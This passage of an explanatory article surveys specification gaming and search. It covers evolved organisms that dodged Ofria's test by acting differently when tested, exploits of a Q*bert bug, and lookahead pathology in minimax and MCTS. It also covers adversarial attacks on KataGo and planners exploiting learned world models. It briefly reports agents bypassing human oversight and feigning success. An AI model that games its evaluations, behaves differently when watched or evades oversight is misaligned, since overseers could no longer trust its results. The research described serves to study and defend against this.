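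Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because organisms evolved that performed the useful calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed a calculation half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could benefit from the calculation afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment and deleting any organism about to copy faster than its ancestors had. The separate test had been exploitable because organisms could behave differently there than they did elsewhere.

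### A circuit tested on a real chip

Testing on real hardware instead of in a simulator removes false predictions, but the score can still omit a requirement. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved circuits on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can rearrange, and measured each candidate's performance on the chip. The task, according to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), was to tell a 1 kilohertz signal from a 10 kilohertz one, and the final circuit did so without a clock or external components.

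Lehman and colleagues report that Thompson's evolved circuit worked perfectly after 5,000 generations, but only at the temperatures in his laboratory. It also depended on manufacturing quirks of the chip it evolved on. Some of its cells had no connection to the part that produced the answer, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. These cells probably affected the rest of the circuit through weak electromagnetic fields.

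The circuit's high score was accurate for the one chip and one laboratory used in the test, so Lehman and colleagues discuss it among the valid solutions. But a manufacturer who needed thousands of copies that worked in summer and winter would have judged it a failure.

### Surprises that were valid

Some strange results turned out to be sound. Antoine Cully and his collaborators wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage to its legs. They used a simulator to build a collection of gaits, searching for the fastest one for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait was possible if no foot ever touched the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Like many exploits, this gait met the literal wording of the task, but it also served the collection's purpose of providing alternatives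 to ordinary walking.

In another experiment, digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients. They could sense when to turn but not where the trail ended, so the experimenters expected even the best organism to take one step too many and lose a little fitness. One organism scored perfectly because it had evolved to count its steps and stop at the end. A fixed count works only on a trail of the right length, so this organism relied on a regularity in its environment, much as Ellefsen's networks relied on the alternation of food and poison. Ellefsen's experiment was about learning, so ignoring the food defeated its purpose, whereas the step counter was an interesting answer to the trail problem.

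Babak Hodjat's system evolved a program to forward one of several input signals, using fewer rules than the task seemed to require. His team suspected a bug in the fitness calculation and tested every possible input, but the program was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it used the order in which the software evaluated them. The team could test every case because the task had a limited number of possible inputs, unlike the task of moving a robot through a simulated world.

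In an experiment with a robot arm, a simulator bug made the task harder. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen noticed that evolving a controller took five times as long as before, because a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. The extra search produced this unusual solution, which did not depend on a false score.

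### How representative are the anecdotes?

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in their field and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. Because the call asked for surprising stories, researchers were unlikely to report runs that went as expected. The collection therefore shows that exploits occur in many kinds of evaluator, but not what fraction of runs produce them.

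Published papers have the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually report the final, successful experiment as if they had run no others, and that exploits often have nothing to do with the question under study. An exploit that someone notices and fixes may therefore go unreported. Lehman and colleagues believe that surprises are common, and suggest surveying practitioners to measure how often they occur.

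Accounts of the same exploit can also differ. Lehman and colleagues say Feldt's brake was on an aircraft carrier, while Feldt describes a runway. That difference doesn't affect the exploit, but the two explanations of the enemy-baiting trick in Q\*bert lead to different conclusions about whether the game had a flaw.

Reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error, also exploit flaws in their environments. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. It reports that agents can learn to break the intended constraints of their training environments and do things the developers thought impossible. Some systems bypassed human oversight in physical manipulation tasks, and a video-game agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to feign success. Most of the anecdotes are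 surprises from research with other aims rather than staged tests of bad behaviour, which makes them better evidence of what happens in ordinary work. But Dharna and colleagues also selected them for interest, so they cannot show whether newer agents exploit flaws more or less often than evolutionary algorithms did.

### Did longer searches find more exploits?

Most of the anecdotes describe a single project and do not compare search budgets. For instance, Sims's published runs typically had 300 creatures in each of 50 to 100 generations, but Lehman and colleagues do not say which generation the falling towers appeared in.

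Among the accounts that mention timing, the time evolution took to exploit a flaw varies. Ofria's organisms got past the test only after their copying rates had stayed constant for a while. In an experiment with GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, false perfect scores appeared suddenly after several generations. Feldt had expected a long search, but his programs exploited the overflow almost immediately.

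Feldt's case is good evidence that an exploit need not take many generations, but weaker evidence that it needs few candidates. In Feldt's published experiment, each generation had 1,000 programs, each tested on 25 simulated landings. If the earlier runs were similar, the first generation alone included 25,000 landings. The overflow was also easy to reach, because a program only had to create an enormous force, whereas the Q\*bert bug required a network to complete a level in a particular way.

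Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared two budgets. They trained three sets of networks with their own evolutionary algorithm and three with one from OpenAI, saving the networks after the equivalent of one hour and five hours on 800 processors. Their algorithm tried 798 variants of a network in each generation, playing one game with each. They tested every saved network on 30 games with slightly different starts. The table gives the average scores on Q\*bert. The runs are ranked separately at each budget, so the scores in a row may come from different runs.

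| Rank | Their algorithm, 1 hour | Their algorithm, 5 hours | OpenAI's, 1 hour | OpenAI's, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,000 | 263,242 | 8,275 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 6,625 | 16,673 | 1,400 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,850 | 5,137 | 1,250 | 4,300 |

None of the one-hour networks showed any sign of the bug, and each scored the same in all 30 of its games. After five hours, one network averaged 263,242. It missed the bug in 22 of its 30 games and scored close to a million in most or all of the other eight, which account for nearly all of the average. A developer who watched one game would have had a 73% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

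The longer search found an exploit that the shorter one had not, but in only one of six runs. The same training time on seven other Atari games produced no similar jump in score. With so few runs, the experiment can't show how the chance of finding the bug depends on the budget. It also didn't separately measure how well the networks played Q\*bert as the game's designers intended, so it shows that the proxy score rose but not what happened to the true score.

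The algorithm's selection rule may have delayed the exploit. It ranks the 798 variants and combines the best 50 into the next network, with more weight for higher ranks. The top variant gets about 8% of the weight whether it scores ten thousand points or a million. A single lucky game therefore has a limited effect, and the exploit can become dominant only if enough variants reach the bug to shift the weighted average toward them.

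## When does more search make a game player stronger, and when does it make it weaker?

The Q\*bert networks gained their extra points through a fault in the game. Chess and Go programs have no such fault to exploit, but they make errors when they score unfinished positions. More search usually makes up for those errors, but in some games it leads to worse moves. In Go, one flaw in the strongest programs has remained even with searches of ten million simulations per move.

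### Strength usually rises with search

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) reports that chess and checkers programs have almost always played better when faster computers let them look further ahead. KataGo, an open-source Go program that combines a neural network with MCTS, also plays better with more search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated that KataGo's strongest network at the time, playing without search, was about as good as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits, as Go programmers call MCTS simulations, it was much stronger than the best humans.

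*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between search and training in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by playing against itself, and found that ten times as much computation in training could replace about 15 times as much computation during play with no loss of strength.

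Jones trained one of these networks with search trees of 64 positions and tested it with trees of other sizes, so any difference in strength came from search during play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to part of these results, and the curve accurately predicted the network's strength at larger search budgets.

A larger network can make a player weaker even when the search budget stays fixed. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero networks of many sizes and gave each one 300 simulations per move. In checkers and in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games tend to converge on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions were unusually common in the training data. The largest networks judged those positions better but judged the more important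 early ones worse. The decline therefore came from training rather than from a larger search.

### How a deeper search can choose worse

Minimax, an older method than MCTS, looks ahead a fixed number of half-moves (turns by one player), called the search depth. The program scores every position at that depth with an evaluation function and works back to the present. It takes the highest score among the available moves at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's, because it assumes the opponent will play well.

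A deep search relies on the same fallible evaluation function as a shallow one, so it may not lead to better moves. In the early 1980s, Nau and Beal independently discovered games in which deeper search leads to worse moves, an effect called lookahead pathology. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes decisions increasingly random.

That work assumed a theoretical model of the evaluation function's errors. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the same effect with a natural evaluation function, in a game that Judea Pearl had invented to study the efficiency of search. The board is a grid of squares, each marked 1 or 0 at random. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, with one player always cutting vertically and the other horizontally. When one square is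 left, the player who moved last wins if it is a 1. Nau's evaluation function counted the 1s in a position, which is sensible because the last player is more likely to win when there are more 1s.

Nau calculated how often minimax would pick the right half when one half wins and the other loses. With up to seven moves left, looking deeper tended to help. In longer games it hurt increasingly often, until the search nearly reached the end. The count of 1s becomes much more accurate towards the end of a game, so the deeper searches started from better estimates but still did worse.

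Zuckerman and colleagues trace the problem to positions in which every move loses. Suppose each position offers two moves, and the evaluation function mistakes a win for a loss or a loss for a win 10% of the time, independently for each position. If the program evaluates a position directly, it has a 10% chance of error. It can also evaluate the two positions that follow and work back:

- If both moves win, the program gets the position wrong only when it misjudges both, which happens 1% of the time.
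- If one move wins, the program misses the win when it misjudges that move and judges the other correctly, which happens 9% of the time.
- If both moves lose, one mistake is enough to make the position look won, which happens 19% of the time.

Looking ahead therefore increases the error only in lost positions. Any interesting game has lost positions, because without them a player could lose only by making a mistake in a won position.

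Such errors can build up over several levels. Suppose every won position in a game has exactly one winning move out of two, with the same 10% error. A program that evaluates the two positions one half-move ahead picks the winning move 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The program's success rate falls to 86% with a search two half-moves deep, 77% at four and 67% at six, although at six it evaluates 64 positions instead of two.

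A form of the optimizer's curse affects minimax at every level of the tree, because choosing the highest score favours overestimated positions and choosing the lowest favours underestimated ones.

### What protects real games

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, simulated several kinds of artificial game to find out which properties affect whether deeper search leads to worse decisions. This pathology was more likely and more severe when each position offered many moves, when nearby positions had dissimilar values, and when the evaluation function could give only a few different scores.

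A lost position looks won if the program misjudges any one of the available moves, so having more moves makes this error more likely. If the program has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each move, the chance of the error is 19% with two moves and 65% with ten.

Similarity between nearby positions has the opposite effect. Suppose one player wins from every position in some part of the tree, each turn offers two moves, and the program has a 10% chance of misjudging each position where its search stops. One half-move earlier, on the losing player's turn, the error rises to 19%, because misjudging either move is enough to go wrong. On the winning player's turn before that, the program has to misjudge both moves, so the error falls to 3.6%. Two half-moves further back, it is 0.5%. Chess has many such regions, since a player who is a queen ahead is usually still winning a few moves later.

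In Pearl's game, by contrast, the squares are independent, so knowing one half of the board doesn't help predict the other. Nau devised a related game to test whether this independence mattered. In the version that Zuckerman and colleagues describe, every move has a value of 1 or −1, and a final square is a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Squares reached by mostly the same moves therefore tend to match. With this change, searching deeper no longer made minimax worse.

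Researchers have disagreed about whether scoring positions on a finer scale prevents pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse moves. When only a few different scores are possible, a deep search often gives every move the same score, so the choice between them is a guess. Early comparisons by Bratko and Gams and by Pearl found that a finer scale didn't prevent pathology, while later simulations by Scheucher and Kaindl found that it sharply reduced errors. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) describes a model with real-valued scores in which modeling the evaluation errors appropriately is enough to remove the pathology.

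Errors in scoring positions also matter less when they are similar across positions. Zuckerman and colleagues cite an experiment on the chess endgame of king and rook against king, in which deeper search could make the scores less accurate but still improve the choice of move. The scores were wrong by similar amounts, so their order stayed roughly right.

Another explanation, from Pearl, is that some moves, such as checkmate, end a game abruptly, so even a fairly shallow search reaches some definite results.

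In chess, deeper search improves play even when the evaluation function contains no information. Beal and Smith found this in experiments in 1994 by giving random scores to the positions at the end of the search, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki. A likely reason is that the highest of many random numbers tends to be larger than the highest of a few. The search therefore favours positions in which the program has many moves and its opponent has few, which is an advantage in chess.

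These protections are incomplete. Nau and colleagues also tested two chess endgames, the African game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. According to Zuckerman and colleagues' account of the results, deeper search helped overall in the chess endgames, but between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological. In the 8-puzzle, 19.7% were pathological, which shows that the effect can occur without an opponent. Kalah was pathological throughout the game when positions offered enough moves. However, this was a simplified kalah with a fixed number of turns and no extra turns, and players could pass by choosing an empty pit.

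Zuckerman and colleagues changed minimax so that it passes back an estimated error with each score. The program evaluates a position directly when looking ahead would give a larger estimated error. In Pearl's game with a 20% evaluation error, their method made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax at a depth of seven. It also beat minimax at every depth they tested in simplified kalah. However, the method can't use alpha-beta pruning, the standard shortcut that lets minimax skip moves that cannot affect the result, so ordinary minimax can search deeper in the same computing time.

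### Lookahead pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS normally rates a move by the average result of its simulations, which makes it weak against shallow traps, positions in which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. Suppose a move allows 30 replies, 29 of them harmless and one leading to checkmate. Minimax rejects the move once it searches deep enough to find the mate. MCTS at first averages the mate with 29 good results, so it rates the move highly. The average falls only as later simulations concentrate on the dangerous reply. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite earlier work in which Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman argued that the UCT form of MCTS tends to misjudge such positions.

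A larger budget should help with a trap like this, because it gives the program more time to find the mate. Nguyen and Ramanujan invented a family of artificial games, which they call critical win-loss games, to test whether a larger budget could instead turn good decisions into bad ones.

In these games, every position is a win for one of the two players. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player to move is winning, the program that generates the game picks one move at random and makes it a winning move. Each other move loses with a fixed probability, called the critical rate, and otherwise wins. At a critical rate of 0, every move from a winning position wins, while at 1, only one does. The program generates positions only when the search reaches them, so it never has to store a whole game, and the true value of every position is known from the start.

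The search also needed an evaluation function with realistic errors, so Nguyen and Ramanujan gave each won or lost position in the artificial game a score drawn at random from Stockfish's scores for chess positions with the same outcome. They generated 500 games for each combination of critical rate, number of moves, type of score and exploration constant (C in the UCT formula). They ran UCT on these games with budgets of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulations and counted how often it chose a winning first move.

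At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions in every setting. UCT could choose well with a tree of 100 positions but worse with one of 10,000. The effect persisted at this rate when the games were 200 or 2,000 half-moves deep instead of 50. At a rate of 0.9, it was clearest when positions offered many moves and C was large, and at 0.5 it was almost absent. Minimax also made worse decisions with more search in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

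More surprisingly, UCT can get worse even with a perfect evaluation function. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove this for games with a critical rate of 1 when

C ≥ √(N³ / (2 ln N))

where N is the number of simulations. A large C favours moves with few visits, and at this value it outweighs any difference in results. The program therefore spreads its simulations evenly and fills the tree level by level, and its score for a move approaches a plain average over all the positions below that move.

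This average becomes less informative about the move as the search gets deeper. In a game with two moves per position, for example, all the positions one half-move after the winning move are wins for the program, compared with half of those after the losing move. Three half-moves after, the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and five half-moves after, they are about 69% and 66%. Each level has twice as many positions as the one before, so the average depends mostly on the deepest levels, where the shares are almost equal. This happens even though every position is scored correctly, because the average includes replies that a sensible opponent would never choose.

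The theorem requires an extremely large C, about 8,500 for 1,000 simulations, whereas Plaat's worked example used 1. The required C also grows with the budget, so the theorem doesn't contradict Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof that UCT eventually finds the best move. But in experiments, Nguyen and Ramanujan often saw pathology at much smaller values of C than the theorem requires. With perfect evaluations, pathology appeared when C was high.

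Chess shares some of this structure. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates for samples of about 20,000 chess positions each, using deep Stockfish searches to decide which moves won. Between 40% and 50% of the positions had critical rates above 0.9. But the rates in chess vary by position, and late in the game most are close to 0 or 1, while every position in an artificial game has the same rate. The artificial evaluation function also draws its errors separately for each position, so it lacks the shared errors that help real programs.

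These experiments show that UCT can get worse with more search, but not that it does so in chess. UCT showed little or no pathology even in Pearl's game, although memory limits kept those tests small. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting UCT's performance against the search budget before using it.

### Can search repair a flawed value network?

The errors in these artificial games are scattered at random. A trained value network can also be wrong about a whole class of positions, and an opponent who knows this can steer the game towards them. Wang and colleagues tested whether KataGo had such a weakness by training a second program, the adversary, for the sole purpose of beating it.

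The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to help predict replies but had no access to the network's weights. It trained first against an early version of KataGo without search, then against later versions, and finally against KataGo with larger search budgets.

When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of its games. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A search of just eight visits per move was a substantial defence against this, cutting the adversary's win rate to 15%. However, the adversary won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search in full.

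Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained a new adversary, which found what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it, which decides the game. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation that went into KataGo.

More search by KataGo weakened the attack but did not come close to stopping it. The adversary, using 600 visits per move, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games against KataGo with a million, and 72% of 50 games against KataGo with ten million. The last two rates differ by only five wins, which could easily be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

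KataGo's forecasts help explain why. For most of a losing game, it typically gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning, and the forecast often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. MCTS uses the same network to choose which moves to simulate more. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search will probably run few simulations of the moves that lead to its capture. Extra simulations correct the mistake only if enough of them follow those moves far enough for the danger to be obvious.

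More search did not help the adversary much either. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and using more than 600 may have hurt. Its search modeled KataGo as playing without search, so searching deeper also meant relying more on a wrong model of the opponent. Wang and colleagues conclude more simply that the adversary's strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead.

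The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to exploit the weakness by studying the adversary's games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server without help from a computer. The expert also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move.

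### Training against the attack

Since search alone wasn't enough, KataGo's developer changed the training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with the cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new version, and it won again with a slightly different cyclic attack.

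In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups.

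New adversaries beat all three defences. The table shows the results with win rates at two search budgets. One figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project by the research institute FAR.AI. Each row has a different adversary.

| KataGo's training | Adversary's wins at the smaller budget | Adversary's wins at the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2022 | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
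| With cyclic positions, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits | 18% at 100,000 visits |
| With cyclic positions, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine-round arms race | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

More search seems to have protected KataGo better after it was trained on the attack. Giving the December 2023 version 16 times as many visits cut the adversary's win rate by more than half, whereas the 2022 version still lost most of its games with over 2,000 times as many. A network that has partly learned to recognise the danger may direct more of its search to the right moves. But the adversaries differed in how well they worked against more search, so the comparison is only suggestive.

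Other adversaries remained effective at large budgets. Tseng and colleagues trained one that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits. The last adversary of the arms race won 42% against the final KataGo at the same budget. The vision transformer played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, but with 65,536 it still lost 78% of its games to a cyclic attack.

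One adversary exploited a different flaw with what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo with 512 visits, but it worked less well against larger searches than the cyclic attacks did.

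Learning to defend against a known attack took fairly little computation. Finding new attacks in the arms race took 18 times as much. The final KataGo was still vulnerable to an adversary that had played no part in the arms race and was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. To a human, the new attacks looked like small variations on the old one and no harder to stop, but what KataGo had learned about one variation did not reliably help it against the next.

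Because the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against an equally strong copy of itself may rarely meet an opponent that tries to surround a ring, and so may never learn that it misjudges such groups. They suggest training against a wider range of attacks, or against a population of different opponents.

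## What happens when the simulator itself is learned?

KataGo evaluated some positions incorrectly, but it always computed the board after a move correctly, because its simulator applies the rules of Go. Engineers often have no such rules for a robot or a video game and have to train a model on recorded data. A search that relies on a learned model can choose a plan because the model predicts events that would never happen.

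### How a planner exploits its model

Researchers call this model exploitation, and it begins with gaps in the data. Suppose a delivery robot learns to drive from recordings of drivers who always braked before corners. The recordings contain no fast turns, but the neural network still makes predictions about them, and these are little better than guesses. It wrongly predicts a skid for some fast turns and wrongly predicts that the tyres will grip for others.

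When the learned model wrongly predicts that the robot will skid on a fast turn, the plan scores lower and the planner discards it, so the robot only misses a chance to save time. But when the model wrongly predicts that the robot will keep its grip, the plan looks faster than any safe one, so the planner selects it. This is the optimizer's curse, made worse because the model's errors are largest where it has the least data. A larger search is more likely to include a fast turn where the model wrongly predicts grip.

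Errors also compound along the plan. Suppose the model adds one centimetre of error to the robot's predicted position at every step, and existing error grows by 10% per step. The prediction is 16 centimetres off after 10 steps and nearly 12 metres off after 50.

Planning further ahead also gives the planner more plans to choose from. With two possible actions at each step, there are two one-step plans and 1,024 ten-step plans. If all plans were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score would be too high by an average of 0.56 for one-step plans and about 3.25 for ten-step plans.

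Real experience can correct the model. If the robot skids and its engineers add the recording to the training data, the next model will probably predict the skid. A model trained once on a fixed set of recordings never gets this correction.

### Agents trained inside a learned game

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents entirely inside a learned version of a video game. In the game, which is based on Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network to predict what would happen next. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to find a controller that survived for as long as possible in the network's version of the game, and tested the controller in the real one.

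A setting called the temperature determined how much randomness the model added to its predictions. The table gives average scores for controllers trained at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game failed to throw fireballs whatever the controller did. The controller survived almost to the time limit in the learned game, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which averaged 210. In other runs, the controller contributed more to the failure by moving in a way that kept the monsters from firing, and it could even make a fireball disappear as it was forming.

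Adding randomness to the learned game made such tricks unreliable, so the controller had to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, it now scored higher in the real game than in the learned one. At 1.30, the learned game was so erratic that the controller learned less from it.

As the temperature rose from 0.50 to 1.15, the proxy score fell by more than half while the true score rose more than fivefold. Ha and Schmidhuber varied the model's randomness rather than the length of the evolutionary search, so the table doesn't show how many generations it took to find the exploits.

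### A ball through the bottom of a cup

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, compared planning with learned models to planning with the simulator that had produced the training data. The five simulated tasks included balancing a pole on a cart, making a two-legged figure walk and getting a humanoid to stand. For each task they had 500 recorded episodes, ranging from random to expert movements. They tuned the planner, a version of the cross-entropy method, on the true simulator before using it with any learned model.

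In one task, a ball hangs from a cup on a string and the planner has to swing it up and into the cup. A common failure was a plan that moved the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model correctly predicted collisions between the ball and the cup for ordinary sequences of actions, but the planner found a sequence for which the prediction was wrong. For the humanoid, the planner found actions that, according to the model, would leave the figure floating in mid-air.

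Lutter and colleagues also compared each plan's predicted reward with the reward it earned. The planner rarely overestimated the reward with the true simulator but often did with learned models, and for the humanoid it did so at nearly every time step. Tasks in which two moving bodies touch were especially prone to exploitation, because a tiny change in position can determine whether the bodies collide.

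Some exploits depended on states that cannot exist. The cart-and-pole data, for instance, give the pole's angle as its sine and cosine, whose squares always add up to 1. Small prediction errors soon produce a pair of numbers that matches no angle. The training data contain no such pairs, so the model's next prediction is arbitrary, and planners very often exploit such predictions.

A model's average prediction error did not reliably predict how well a planner would do with it. In the ball-and-cup task, the planner earned a high reward only with models that predicted in coarse time steps, although their error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. The exact path of the ball after a bounce hardly matters for this task, but a plan fails if it depends on the ball passing through the cup.

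Except for the humanoid, rewards with the best learned models were only slightly lower than with the true simulator, so exploitation did not ruin planning in general. The planner used the same settings for every learned model, with 200 or 500 candidate plans each time, so these results don't show whether a larger search would have exploited the models more.

### Giving MuZero more simulations

Experiments with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, did vary the search budget. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), combines MCTS with a model that learns the game's behaviour from play. One neural network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another predicts the next hidden state and any points scored from the current hidden state and an action. A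 third estimates the value of a hidden state and produces a policy prior, which gives each action a probability of being worth trying. The search uses the prior to decide how to divide its simulations among the actions.

During training, MuZero's networks learn only to predict rewards, values and the search's choice of moves, up to five steps ahead, so the hidden state doesn't have to describe the board or screen. The search is limited to legal moves in the current position, but further down the tree it relies on what the networks have learned. There it may consider illegal moves or continue after the game has ended.

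In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds, and tested it with up to 10 seconds per move. It kept improving with more search time and matched AlphaZero, which used the exact rules. In Atari games, they trained it with 50 simulations. Its average score across 57 games rose until about 100 simulations, then levelled off, and fell slightly with much larger searches. They suggest that the learned model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

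An average over 57 games can hide larger losses in some of them. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained smaller versions of MuZero and reported results for five games separately. More simulations made the program stronger in 9-by-9 Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. They made no difference in Pong, which the program had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. These programs had trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, so the decline began at more than a hundred times the training budget.

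In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained agents on seven tasks with 10 to 50 simulations, then tested them with up to 625. Using search improved the median reward by 7.4 percentage points over the policy prior alone, but the median reward was 4.7 points lower at 625 simulations than at the training budget. More search helped a little in two tasks, the puzzle game Sokoban and a swinging double pendulum, but hurt in Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman.

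They also varied the search during training, then tested the resulting policy prior without search. A larger budget generally produced a better prior, but in many tasks too many simulations made it worse. The maximum depth of the tree mattered surprisingly little. Looking two steps ahead was enough for reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban. Deeper trees still helped in Go, Sokoban, Ms. Pacman and the pendulum task, but hurt in Minipacman.

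In all these experiments, performance means the score in the real game. The declines are mostly small, partly because MuZero's search averages many predictions instead of using only the best one.

### Is the model to blame, or the value function?

Errors in the value function can also make a larger search choose worse moves, as they did in the games that showed lookahead pathology. To separate these errors from those of the learned model, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's model with the real game simulator and left the other networks unchanged.

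In one experiment, agents trained on a few Minipacman mazes were tested on mazes of a different kind. With the learned model, the reward rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the real simulator, it began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. Errors in the model therefore caused the earlier decline, but the reward eventually fell even with a perfect simulator because the search still relied on a value function and a policy prior that had never been trained on such mazes.

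In another test, they replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. This search ignored the policy prior and chose the action with the highest value it had found. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the program used the real simulator. Sokoban offers five actions at each step, so a search of five positions tries each action once and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Choosing actions this way was much worse than following the policy prior without searching.

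This probably happened because the value function had learned mostly from actions the program tended to take. Its estimates for other actions had larger errors, and choosing the action with the highest estimate favoured actions whose values were overestimated.

### How the policy prior limits exploitation

Learned models have the same weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained MuZero on Breakout and on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. From many points in a game, the study compared the model's predicted reward with the real one for every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. Even for the actions MuZero normally took, errors grew with the number of steps.

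They then searched with the learned model in two ways, one guided by the policy prior and one giving every action the same prior probability. To test the model itself, they replaced the value function with random playouts inside the model. Without the policy prior, search failed completely in Breakout and the landing task, and did much worse in the pole task than the same search with the real simulator.

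With the prior, more simulations improved the results in all three tasks. In the two control tasks, the search eventually did slightly better than the prior alone. In Breakout, the program would have scored at least as high without searching, however many simulations it ran, so the rising curve alone could wrongly suggest that the search was working well.

In the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that searches guided by the prior stayed closer to MuZero's usual behaviour and that the model's predictions for them were more accurate. The prior therefore saves time by pointing to promising moves and also keeps the search away from actions on which the model has had little training. But a better strategy may require actions that MuZero rarely takes, and the model is least able to predict how well such a strategy would work. In the two control tasks, models from early in training made large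 errors when predicting the results of the better policies that the same agents learned later.

The prior's influence also shrinks as the search grows. In MuZero's selection rule, an action's bonus from the prior falls as its visits accumulate, while the bonus for an unlikely, rarely visited action slowly grows. A search of 50 simulations may never try such an action, but one of 5,000 probably will, and if the model overestimates the result, later simulations will follow the same path.

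### Why Go and Atari differ

A Go board shows everything that matters, and each move changes it according to fixed rules. An Atari program gets several recent frames of a video screen, which may leave out important facts. In Ms. Pacman, for instance, the ghosts are edible for a while and then become dangerous again, and a few frames don't show exactly when that will happen.

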